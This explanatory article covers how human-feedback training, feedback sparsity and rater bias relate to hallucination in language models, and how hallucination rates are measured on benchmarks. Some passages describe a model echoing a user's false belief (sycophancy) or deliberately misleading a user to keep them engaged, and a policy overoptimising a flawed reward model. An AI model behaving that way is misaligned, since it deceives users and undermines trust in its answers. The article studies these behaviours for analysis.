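# Hallucination in language models trained with human feedback: how sparse or poor feedback contributes to it

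## What hallucination is and how training on human feedback works

In May 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, for Kalai's birthday. The prompt ended with, "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts, the model answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) also reports that three popular chatbots, when asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation, gave three different titles from three different universities. None of the titles or years was correct.

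Such an error is usually called a hallucination. Hallucination also occurs with facts other than private details about researchers, and in models more recent than those of early 2025. In November 2025 the same team asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what the letters PGGB stand for. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the answers were a made-up statistical term, a made-up investment fund and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The letters can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain. Each model could have abstained, that is, declined to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) classes responses as right answers, wrong answers or abstentions, and ranks an abstention above a wrong answer.

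Developers train chatbots on human judgements of their answers, partly to make the answers more truthful, but the trained chatbots still state falsehoods confidently. This may be because the judgements are too few or too poor for the chatbots to learn the difference between a true answer and a merely convincing one.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false, or that its source material does not support. If a user asks for a fact, such as a birthday, without supplying a document, the answer is judged against what is true in the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. If the user supplies a document and asks for a summary, the summary is judged against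 the document. In another of the paper's examples, an article says that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations, but the model's summary says that the company exceeded them.

A summary can fail even when the information it adds is true. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) describe a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and then adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may well be right, but the addition is unsupported if the supplied text does not contain it.

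The two standards can also conflict. Suppose a user supplies a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Liu and colleagues point out that a researcher who works on summaries would mark this as a hallucination, while one who works on general questions would not. They propose that every test specify which body of facts it checks against and which source takes priority when sources disagree. The tester then breaks the answer into atomic claims, each a single checkable statement, and the answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. The tester labels claims that nobody can settle "unknown". This rule is narrower than the one common in work on summaries, which counts any unsupported claim as a hallucination.

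Many papers classify hallucinations as "intrinsic" or "extrinsic", but they define the terms differently. For Alansari and Luqman, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds material that the source cannot confirm. For Kalai and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the user's prompt, and an extrinsic one conflicts with the training data or the outside world. Their example of an intrinsic hallucination is DeepSeek-V3, which was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered two or three in ten trials, when there is only one. The plainer terms "error of fact" and "unsupported text" avoid this confusion.

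Nonsensical output is a separate problem from plausible but false output. An influential 2023 survey definition of hallucination, which Liu and colleagues quote in their history of the term, covered "nonsensical" as well as unfaithful output. That suited older models, which Alansari and Luqman note were far more limited in generating text and often produced output that any reader could see was wrong. A rater can reject gibberish without special knowledge, but has to know Kalai's birthday to reject 15-06 as the answer.

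Hallucination is harder to separate from lying and from agreeing with the user, because the model's words can be identical in all three cases. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and generate a likely-sounding completion, which is hallucination. It may have access to mixed evidence but echo what the user seems to believe because training rewarded agreement, which researchers call sycophancy. Or it may be pursuing an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief would serve. Only this last case resembles a lie. Before anyone claims that a model is doing this, Shi and colleagues want evidence that it has the objective, that it internally represents misleading the user as a way to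 advance that objective, and that it selected the false statement for that reason.

We can test for sycophancy fairly simply by asking the question again without the user's opinion and seeing whether the answer changes. Lying is harder to test for. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain that to measure honesty they would have had to compare a model's output with its "belief", which they had no way to determine. They instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether the model's statements were true.

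Li, Yi and Chen (2025), writing about regulation in *Beyond Accuracy*, define hallucination much more broadly, to include flattery, oversimplification and a false impression of consensus. That may be sensible for a regulator, since all of these can mislead a reader, but it makes causes harder to trace. Training for human approval can encourage sycophancy in an obvious way, but it has no such obvious link to a wrong birthday. Counting both as hallucination would therefore make human feedback look like a cause of hallucination simply because of the definition.

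### From raw text to a trained assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers train a network on a very large collection of text to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

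That loss doesn't measure whether a sentence is true. Models easily learn that a date should follow "was born on", but if the text mentions a birthday once or never, there is no pattern from which they can learn the right date. Prediction alone also trains a model to imitate what people wrote, including their mistakes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but that nobody wants it to assert the misconception in half of its answers.

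The later stages of training are meant to close this gap. The classic example is InstructGPT, a family of models that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built from the pretrained model GPT-3. The first stage after pretraining was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. About 40 contractors supplied the examples, and the training set had roughly 13,000 prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers and the contractors.

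Good examples are slow to write, and comparing answers is easier, so the team next collected preferences. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine model-generated answers. Each ranking was then split into preference pairs, which consist of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the one the contractor preferred. Four ranked answers yield 6 pairs, and nine yield 36.

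From these pairs the developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from the supervised model, by replacing its final layer with one that outputs a score. What connects scores to human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then

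P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where σ, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Say answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices raters actually made become as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), so a pair that the model ranks correctly by one point costs 0.31, and a pair it ranks the wrong way round by one point costs 1.31.

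The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, and no particular score means "true". If raters chose a confident wrong date over "I don't know" 73% of the time, a reward model that fitted their choices perfectly would score the wrong date one point higher.

The last stage, reinforcement learning, gives reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) its name. The language model, now called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this, with about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. A reward model with 6 billion parameters scored the answers in place of human raters, even when the policy had 175 billion.

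Left to itself, this process would push the policy towards whatever the reward model happened to overrate. This is overoptimisation: the score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy in effect maximises the average of

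r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose an answer has a reward of 2 and the policy has made it twenty times as likely as it was at the start. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3 and the net reward is 1.7. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones.

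The penalty can keep a false statement likely even when the feedback correctly scores it lower. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best possible policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), so the starting model's probabilities still affect the result. Suppose the starting model was 50 times as likely to produce a certain wrong date as to abstain, and the reward model scores abstention one point higher. With β at 0.5, the best possible policy still favours the wrong date by nearly 7 to 1. With β at 0.1, it favours abstention by about 440 to 1, but the weaker penalty also leaves the policy freer to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

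Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the same relation between reward and probability to train the policy directly on the preference pairs, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It still limits drift from the starting model because its loss measures both answers' probabilities relative to that model.

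### Sparse feedback and poor feedback

"Sparse" feedback has two meanings in this literature, both discussed in *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024). One is low coverage, where human judgements exist for only a small share of possible prompts and answers. The paper splits coverage into two ratios, both tiny: the fraction of all possible prompts that raters saw, and the fraction of possible answers to those prompts that they judged. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size the paper cites for Meta's LLaMA, can form about 10^450 different sequences of a hundred tokens. Almost all of those are gibberish, so the figure exaggerates the problem, but InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts, at nine answers each, would still come to fewer than 300,000 judged answers. Only 12.4% of the prompts were open-ended factual questions. The reward model has to extrapolate to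 prompts and answers that raters did not judge, and it can get them wrong.

Feedback can also be sparse in the sense that it lacks detail. Raters usually judge a complete answer, so the model receives a single reward after the last token. If a 300-word biography contains one invented date, the score doesn't show where the error is. Rating more biographies would improve coverage but wouldn't solve this problem. Scoring each sentence in a handful of biographies would help locate errors, though coverage would stay low.

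Feedback can also be poor even when it is plentiful and detailed, because the judgements are random, uninformed or biased with respect to truth. The Bradley-Terry formula shows how differently these flaws affect the reward. If careful, informed raters chose a true answer over a false one 90% of the time, the reward difference would be 2.2 in favour of the truth.

Random error comes from slips and inattention. If one label in five flips at random, the true answer wins only 74% of comparisons, and the difference shrinks to about 1. The difference still favors the true answer, so the reward model can learn the right ranking with enough labels. Ignorance is worse, because raters who cannot tell which answer is true, and have nothing else to go on, will split evenly. The difference then falls to zero however many raters the developer hires. Bias is a systematic preference for something other than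 truth. If 60% of raters choose the false answer because it sounds more confident, the difference becomes −0.4, and more labels of the same kind only strengthen the evidence for the wrong ranking. In practice, ignorance tends to turn into bias, since raters who cannot check a claim still have to choose an answer and will do so on some other basis.

The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement must come from carelessness and some from ignorance, but some is surely legitimate difference of taste, and we can't tell from the figure how much each contributes. Raters who agree can also both be wrong, because they can share a misconception. A reward model gives each answer a single score, which, as Chaudhari and colleagues point out, averages over people who want different things.

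Some bias also came from the instructions. During training, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first when it conflicted with other aims. In the final evaluations, they asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the team really cared about. They acknowledged the difference and left the harder design decisions to future work.

### Why a released model cannot settle the question

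After pretraining, InstructGPT learned from human writing and human rankings, so changes in its behaviour at that stage had few possible causes. There are more possible causes in current models, because developers also use AI judgements and automatically checked rewards. With AI judgements, one language model labels the preference pairs for another. Rafailov and colleagues describe a version where people contribute little beyond a written rubric. With automatically checked rewards, a program computes the reward by comparing an answer with a known solution or with retrieved evidence. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final result with the correct one, and no person expresses a preference.

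When a released chatbot invents a fact, the cause may lie in pretraining, the example answers, human preferences, another model's preferences or an automatic scoring rule. Any of these could explain DeepSeek-V3's three dates. Published opinions on RLHF do not settle which cause is responsible. Li and colleagues argue that RLHF may amplify inaccurate and misleading answers, while Kalai and colleagues list it, with DPO and training on AI feedback, among the methods that have reduced hallucinations such as common misconceptions. Both could be right about different models and different feedback.

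To test how feedback affects hallucination, experimenters can train several copies of one pretrained model that differ only in the feedback, such as the number of preference pairs or whether the raters could look things up. They then ask every copy the same questions and count both false answers and abstentions, since a copy can make fewer errors just by declining to answer more often. Comparing a new release with its predecessor is less useful because size, data and rewards usually change together.

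## How hallucination rates are measured

A tester who asks several copies of a model the same questions can count each copy's right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Developers and journalists often reduce these counts to a single percentage, the hallucination rate. There are at least three ways to compute it, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Three rates from the same answers

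Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 30. Model B gets 90 right and 9 wrong, and abstains on 1.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 10 of 100 = 10% | 9 of 100 = 9% |
| questions the model attempted | 10 of 70 = 14% | 9 of 99 = 9% |
| questions the model did not answer correctly | 10 of 40 = 25% | 9 of 10 = 90% |

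The rate of false answers among all questions is the chance that someone who asks such a question gets a false answer. The rate among attempted questions matters more to a reader who already has an answer and wonders whether to trust it. B does better on both measures. But when B lacks the right answer, it nearly always makes one up, while A usually abstains. Only the rate among questions not answered correctly shows this difference.

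AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses that share for its widely quoted hallucination rates. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula as incorrect answers divided by the sum of incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. A model with a rate of 90% on this definition may, like B, be wrong on fewer than one question in ten.

The AA-Omniscience rate can also rise when a model learns something. Suppose A learns the answers to 20 of the 30 questions it used to decline, so that it now has 80 right, 10 wrong and 10 abstentions. It makes as many false statements as before, but its rate has doubled from 25% to 50%. The rate is therefore a poor way to compare a small model with a large one. It is better suited to experiments on feedback, where all the copies start from the same pretrained model and know roughly the same things, so a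 change in the rate mostly reflects a change in willingness to guess.

A model that abstains on all 100 questions makes no errors but is useless, so a hallucination rate should be reported with a measure of knowledge. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, but on its own it favours guessing because an abstention scores nothing. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which gives A 50 and B 81. The company's overall index of models uses the same test, and according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy makes up 10% of the index and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. A would score 9.75 of those 15 points and B would score 9.5. The same answers therefore put B far ahead on the net score and slightly behind in the index.

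### Short factual questions

Short answers are the easiest to check. SimpleQA, a test from 2024, contains difficult questions that each have one short, indisputable answer. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, note that the answers must also stay the same over time. The tester asks the model a question, and a second language model compares the reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. PersonQA, an OpenAI test, applies this method to publicly available facts about people. A birthday, for example, suits the method well because only one date is correct.

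SimpleQA has become too easy for models that can search the web. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with search, on a test where about 3% of the questions are faulty. Developers have moved to revised or harder sets, such as *SimpleQA Verified*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of that set correctly, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests of a new model).

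The same card covers ECLeKTic, a multilingual test built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of the questions incorrectly and replied "Unsure" to 55.2%. If the remaining 32.7% were correct, wrong answers made up 27% of the questions it attempted and 18% of those it did not answer correctly. The summary goes too far in calling the model well calibrated on this evidence. More than a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong, and judging calibration, which is agreement between confidence and accuracy, would require its stated confidence in each answer.

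*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest published comparison of current models. Its test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from taxation to programming libraries, which a language model wrote from academic and industry sources. The models under test answer each question once, without tools, and a grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

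When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, all but three of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 26% or 28% (the announcement gives both figures). GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the most accurate models on the test, but their hallucination rates were more than three times as high because they guessed at most of the questions they could not answer correctly.

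The results page of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* shows that the best net score rose quickly, from 4.8 at launch to 44, for GPT-6 Astra, by 5 September 2026. On that date, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. It has about a billion parameters, too few to store many obscure facts. Its low rate means only that when it failed to give the right answer, it almost never gave a definite wrong one.

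In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that nearly all models could answer, added new questions, and fixed ambiguous ones. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions are harder, so a drop between versions isn't evidence that a model has gotten worse.

On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, answering 68% of all questions correctly.

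Those figures give rough counts of right and wrong answers, if the net score is still right answers minus wrong ones. Fable 5.1 had 68 right answers per 100 questions and a net score of 46, so it must have given about 22 wrong answers, roughly 70% of the questions it did not answer correctly. For Carbon, a net score of 54 and a rate of 11% imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Carbon therefore gave far fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.1, but also fewer right ones.

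### Long answers, claim by claim

A biography or a medical explanation has no single reference answer. Later methods for checking such text follow the approach of FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model splits the answer into claims that each state a single fact, the tester checks each claim against a body of evidence, and the score is the share of claims that the evidence supports. A biography with 40 claims, two of them unsupported, scores 95%.

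Later methods replaced a fixed body of evidence with web search. Fan and colleagues describe the most common one, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE). SAFE first rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. A language model then writes a search query, reads the snippets Google returns, and uses them to write the next query. After five rounds, it decides whether the results support the claim.

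A score of this kind measures only precision, so a model can improve it by writing less. An answer that consists of one correct fact about a person scores 100%. Testers therefore often also report recall, which is how much of the relevant information the answer contains. Fan and colleagues instead sample the same number of claims from every answer. This removes the reward for brevity, though a model could still lower its error rate by making vague claims.

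Counting answers instead of claims changes the hallucination rate as much as the denominators in the table above do. The news site Aigazine reports both figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI tested on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. The model made errors in 0.8% of its claims, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, the figures were 1.5% and 8.8%.

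An error rate that looks negligible per claim may still matter to someone who relies on a whole answer, because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of claims. If each claim had a 0.8% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with 50 claims would have a 33% chance of containing at least one falsehood. Real errors probably cluster, because a model that gets one fact about a person wrong will often get others wrong too, and this would lower the share of answers affected.

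### Faithfulness to a supplied document

To test faithfulness, the tester gives the model a text to summarise or use to answer questions, and a judge looks for statements that the text does not support. The judge does not need to search for outside evidence and can mostly avoid disputes about what is true in the world.

The software company Vectara has ranked models this way since 2023. At first it used its own detection model, which classified summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their source. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, which the company developed after running into the limits of such detectors. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and then answering from them.) FaithJudge gives a general language model a pool of hallucinations that people have marked, to guide its judgement of new ones. Vectara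 has also moved its leaderboard to a larger and harder set of documents.

A model can score well when it answers from a supplied document and poorly when it answers from memory. Google's FACTS tests measure both, and Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists the scores. At staying within a supplied document, GPT-5 scored 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%. On factual questions answered from memory, GPT-5 scored 55.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 76.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1% with documents and 30.6% from memory.

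An accuracy score does not separate wrong answers from abstentions. Hacks/Hackers concludes from Gemini 3 Pro's overall accuracy of 68.8% that even the best model gets facts wrong about a third of the time, but some of the remaining responses may have been abstentions. Opus 4.5's accuracy of 30.6% could come from a model that invents most of its answers or from one that declines most questions and so rarely hallucinates.

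Fan and colleagues object to document tests for a different reason. To pass, a model must use only the supplied text when told to, so the tests partly measure how well it follows instructions. Following instructions is one of the main things human feedback teaches, so a model that adds less unsupported material after RLHF may have learned to obey the instruction and still be just as likely to invent someone's birthday when it has no document.

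### Citations in a conversation

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard, which combines several of these methods and is much harder. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half from papers with more than 1,000. A separate language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, one after each of the first two answers, so every conversation has three turns. The model under test must cite sources for its factual claims in every turn.

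A judging system then extracts claims that come with a reference, searches for the source, and opens the full text, including PDF files. It keeps searching until it has enough evidence or has made five attempts. For each claim, it checks whether the cited source exists and matches the details given (reference grounding) and whether that source supports the claim (content grounding). A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

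HalluHard counts a true statement with the wrong citation as a hallucination, but does not count a false statement with no citation. Its rate therefore measures unsupported text, which only partly overlaps with factual error. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge instead looks for packages and functions that do not exist, and marks the whole response as a hallucination if it finds one. The published average combines the share of programming responses marked this way with the share of claims marked as hallucinations in the other three domains.

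Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0%, and GPT-5.2-thinking had 53.8%. Search brought these down to 30.2% and 38.2%. Both models date from late 2025 and have successors, so the figures tell us more about where search helps than about the current state of the art. The research questions show this most clearly:

| Research questions | Reference failures | Content failures |
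|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search, both models nearly stopped citing papers that do not exist, but for about half of its claims, GPT-5.2-thinking cited a real paper that did not support the claim. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to the models being unable to open PDFs from the links they found. A model that sees only a title and an abstract can easily write a plausible sentence about the results, and a reader who clicks on the link will find a real paper.

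Search did not lower the hallucination rate in every domain. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking's rate on legal questions rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Opus 4.5's rate on programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. Each figure is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 responses, so increases this small could be due to chance, but neither result shows the large improvement seen on research questions.

A test that stops after one answer misses errors that carry over to later turns and changes in the hallucination rate. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later in the conversation. Hallucination rates rose over the three turns in the domains that require citations but fell in programming, apparently because the follow-up questions there became narrower.

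More reasoning before the answer did not always lower the hallucination rate. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with reasoning switched off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The model also wrote more at higher effort, which gave it more chances to make a false claim.

### Errors by the judge

Nearly all of these tests use one language model to grade another. To check their judge model, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students annotate more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took about ten hours. The judge matched the students' agreed labels on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content decisions. SAFE, which reads only search snippets, matched them on 94.0% and 81.8%. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of content decisions, so some of these claims are hard even for people to judge.

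A 12% error matters more when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on 12% of true claims and 12% of false ones. If 30% of a model's claims are hallucinations, the measured rate will be about 35%, which is tolerable. If only 1% are hallucinations, the measured rate will be nearly 13%, almost all of it false alarms. A judge that is adequate for HalluHard would therefore be useless for confirming the 0.8% in OpenAI's card. OpenAI also used an AI grader, with web access. If that grader wrongly flagged even one true claim in 200, false alarms would account for more than half of the reported rate.

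Real judges also make systematic errors. A judge that cannot find the supporting passage will mark a true claim as unsupported, and this happens most with obscure facts. A judge that has the same misconception as the model under test will accept a false claim. Another concern is that a judge may favour models from its own family. HalluHard uses GPT-5-mini as its judge and also used it to write the research and medical questions, while AA-Omniscience uses GPT-5.6 Luna as its judge. For a different test, of office work, Artificial Analysis uses a panel of judges from three companies to reduce this bias.

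Reference answers make grading easier, but they can be wrong. Fan and colleagues report that 3% of the reference answers in SimpleQA are false. A model that answered every question correctly on such a test would score 97%. AA-Omniscience defines the hallucination rate as the share of uncredited responses that are wrong answers rather than abstentions, so this model's rate would be 100%, because it never abstained. As models improve, this rate depends more on mistakes in the answer key.

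Simple mistakes in running a test can also make scores wrong. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026. In a change log entry dated 22 September, it reported revising the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 graded health conversations, because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

### Test questions and ordinary use

Training data can contain a published test's questions together with their answers, a problem known as contamination. A model may then recite an answer that it would not otherwise have known. Tests of factual recall are spoiled by exposure to the questions and answers, but the facts being tested are supposed to be in the training data. Fan and colleagues chose papers published no later than 2023 so that the models would have seen them.

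The usual defence is to keep most questions private and compare scores on the public and private sets. Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models when it launched version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience. Net scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991, and the public score was 0.2 points lower on average. Since the company had only just replaced its public questions, this mainly shows that the two sets are equally difficult. The comparison will be more informative for later models, which could have trained on the public questions and would be suspect if they did much better on those than on the private ones.

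Tests also contain harder questions than people usually ask. GPT-5-thinking had a hallucination rate of 64.8% on HalluHard, while 1.1% of its claims were wrong on OpenAI's imitation of ChatGPT conversations. Both figures could be correct, because HalluHard requires detailed claims about obscure material with a citation for each, which most people don't need when they ask a chatbot for help with an email. On LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented topics, the GPT-5 family has a rate of about 1% even without web access. OpenAI similarly cautions in its GPT-6 Astra card that error rates on its deliberately difficult safety tests do not represent average use.

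The measured rate also depends on whether questions are about invented subjects or obscure real ones. In an additional experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and some about real but little-known ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and made up answers more often about the real ones. A test that used only invented names would therefore underestimate the hallucination rate, because models have more trouble with subjects that appear occasionally in their training data than with subjects that don't appear at all.

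Developers can get closer to ordinary use by taking prompts from real conversations, but the choice of conversations introduces its own selection bias. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The remaining error rate cannot be calculated from a relative reduction alone, because a fall from 40% to 19% and a fall from 2% to 0.95% are both 52.5%. The flagged conversations also include only errors that somebody noticed, so they miss cases where a user believed an invented date and had no reason to flag it.

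## Gaps in knowledge that exist before feedback begins

RLHF starts from a model that already has most of its factual knowledge and already makes things up. Pretraining determines, for example, which people's birthdays the model can recall. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers, some of which contain facts it lacks. If a chatbot invents a date, the error may therefore come from either stage, even if the later feedback was good.

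### Why a pretrained model makes errors

Training text contains mistakes, and models repeat them. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would produce a model that makes errors even if every training document were true, because generating valid text is at least as hard as distinguishing it from invalid text.

Take all the plausible statements of some kind, such as claims about people's birthdays, and call the valid ones V and the false ones E. Now build a test in which half of the items come from the training distribution, and so are valid, and the other half are random draws from E. Any language model can take this test as a classifier. It accepts a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, and rejects it otherwise. The result is

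error rate ≥ 2 × (classification error) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration in a narrow sense. It is the gap between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution assign to the statements the model accepts.

The factor of 2 comes from counting the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the classifier accepts 10% of the false statements. Each of them has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least 10% of what the model generates. Suppose it also rejects 30% of the valid text. If δ is zero, the model gives the same total probability, 30%, to everything below the threshold. If there are few valid statements, they can account for very little of that 30%, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of it must go to false statements, which, added to the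 earlier 10%, means the model generates falsehoods about 40% of the time. Valid and false items each make up half of the test, so the classifier's error rate is the average of 10% and 30%, which is 20%, or half the model's rate.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid responses to wrong ones, |V|/|E|, is about 0.5%. If the training text never gives that birthday, the classifier has no way to tell the right date from the wrong ones and can do no better than chance. A classification error of 50% puts the language model's error rate close to 100%.

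Classification can also fail when the information is present but the model is too weak to use it. Kalai and colleagues cite an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. It cannot determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind", because it uses only the words "out of". If "he" and "she" are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. They explain DeepSeek-V3's miscounting of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" similarly. The model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K), while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells it out letter by letter and counts correctly.

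### Facts that appear only once

We can also use the training text to estimate how many facts a model is missing. Suppose the text contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. An estimator that Alan Turing devised takes the share of items seen exactly once, here 20%, as the probability that the next item will be new. In more text of the same kind, about one birthday mention in five would therefore concern a birthday the model had never seen.

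About 20% of the time, a model that reproduces the statistics of such text will have to state a birthday it doesn't know, and nearly all of those birthdays will be wrong. Kalai and Vempala proved a bound of this kind for statements without prompts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions and to models that can abstain. The model may still get the facts it saw once right, since it may have memorised them, but the number of these facts indicates how many others the text leaves out.

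With N training examples, of which a share s concern facts seen exactly once, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers per question. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates and δ at zero, the lower bound on the error rate is only about 8% for a million examples, because the third term is still large. It rises to about 18% for a hundred million examples. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model with an error rate of about 20% exists, so the bound can't be much higher for large N.

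The proof assumes that each correct answer is random and independent of the others, that there is only one way to write it, and that users ask about each person as often as that person appears in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the training text contains mistakes or states facts in several ways. Other departures from the assumptions would reduce errors, since people ask about celebrities more than about strangers, and many facts are partly predictable, such as a country of birth from a surname. The 20% figure therefore applies to an idealised collection of birthdays and can't be used as a chatbot's hallucination rate.

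The most important assumption is that δ, the measure of miscalibration, is small. Pretraining tends to make it small, because if the model gave too little total probability to the statements it accepts, scaling up their probabilities would reduce the training loss. But a model that replied "I don't know" to every question about an unseen birthday would make no errors and still be miscalibrated in the sense used in this proof. Its δ would be about 20%, because text that mentions someone's birthday normally gives the date.

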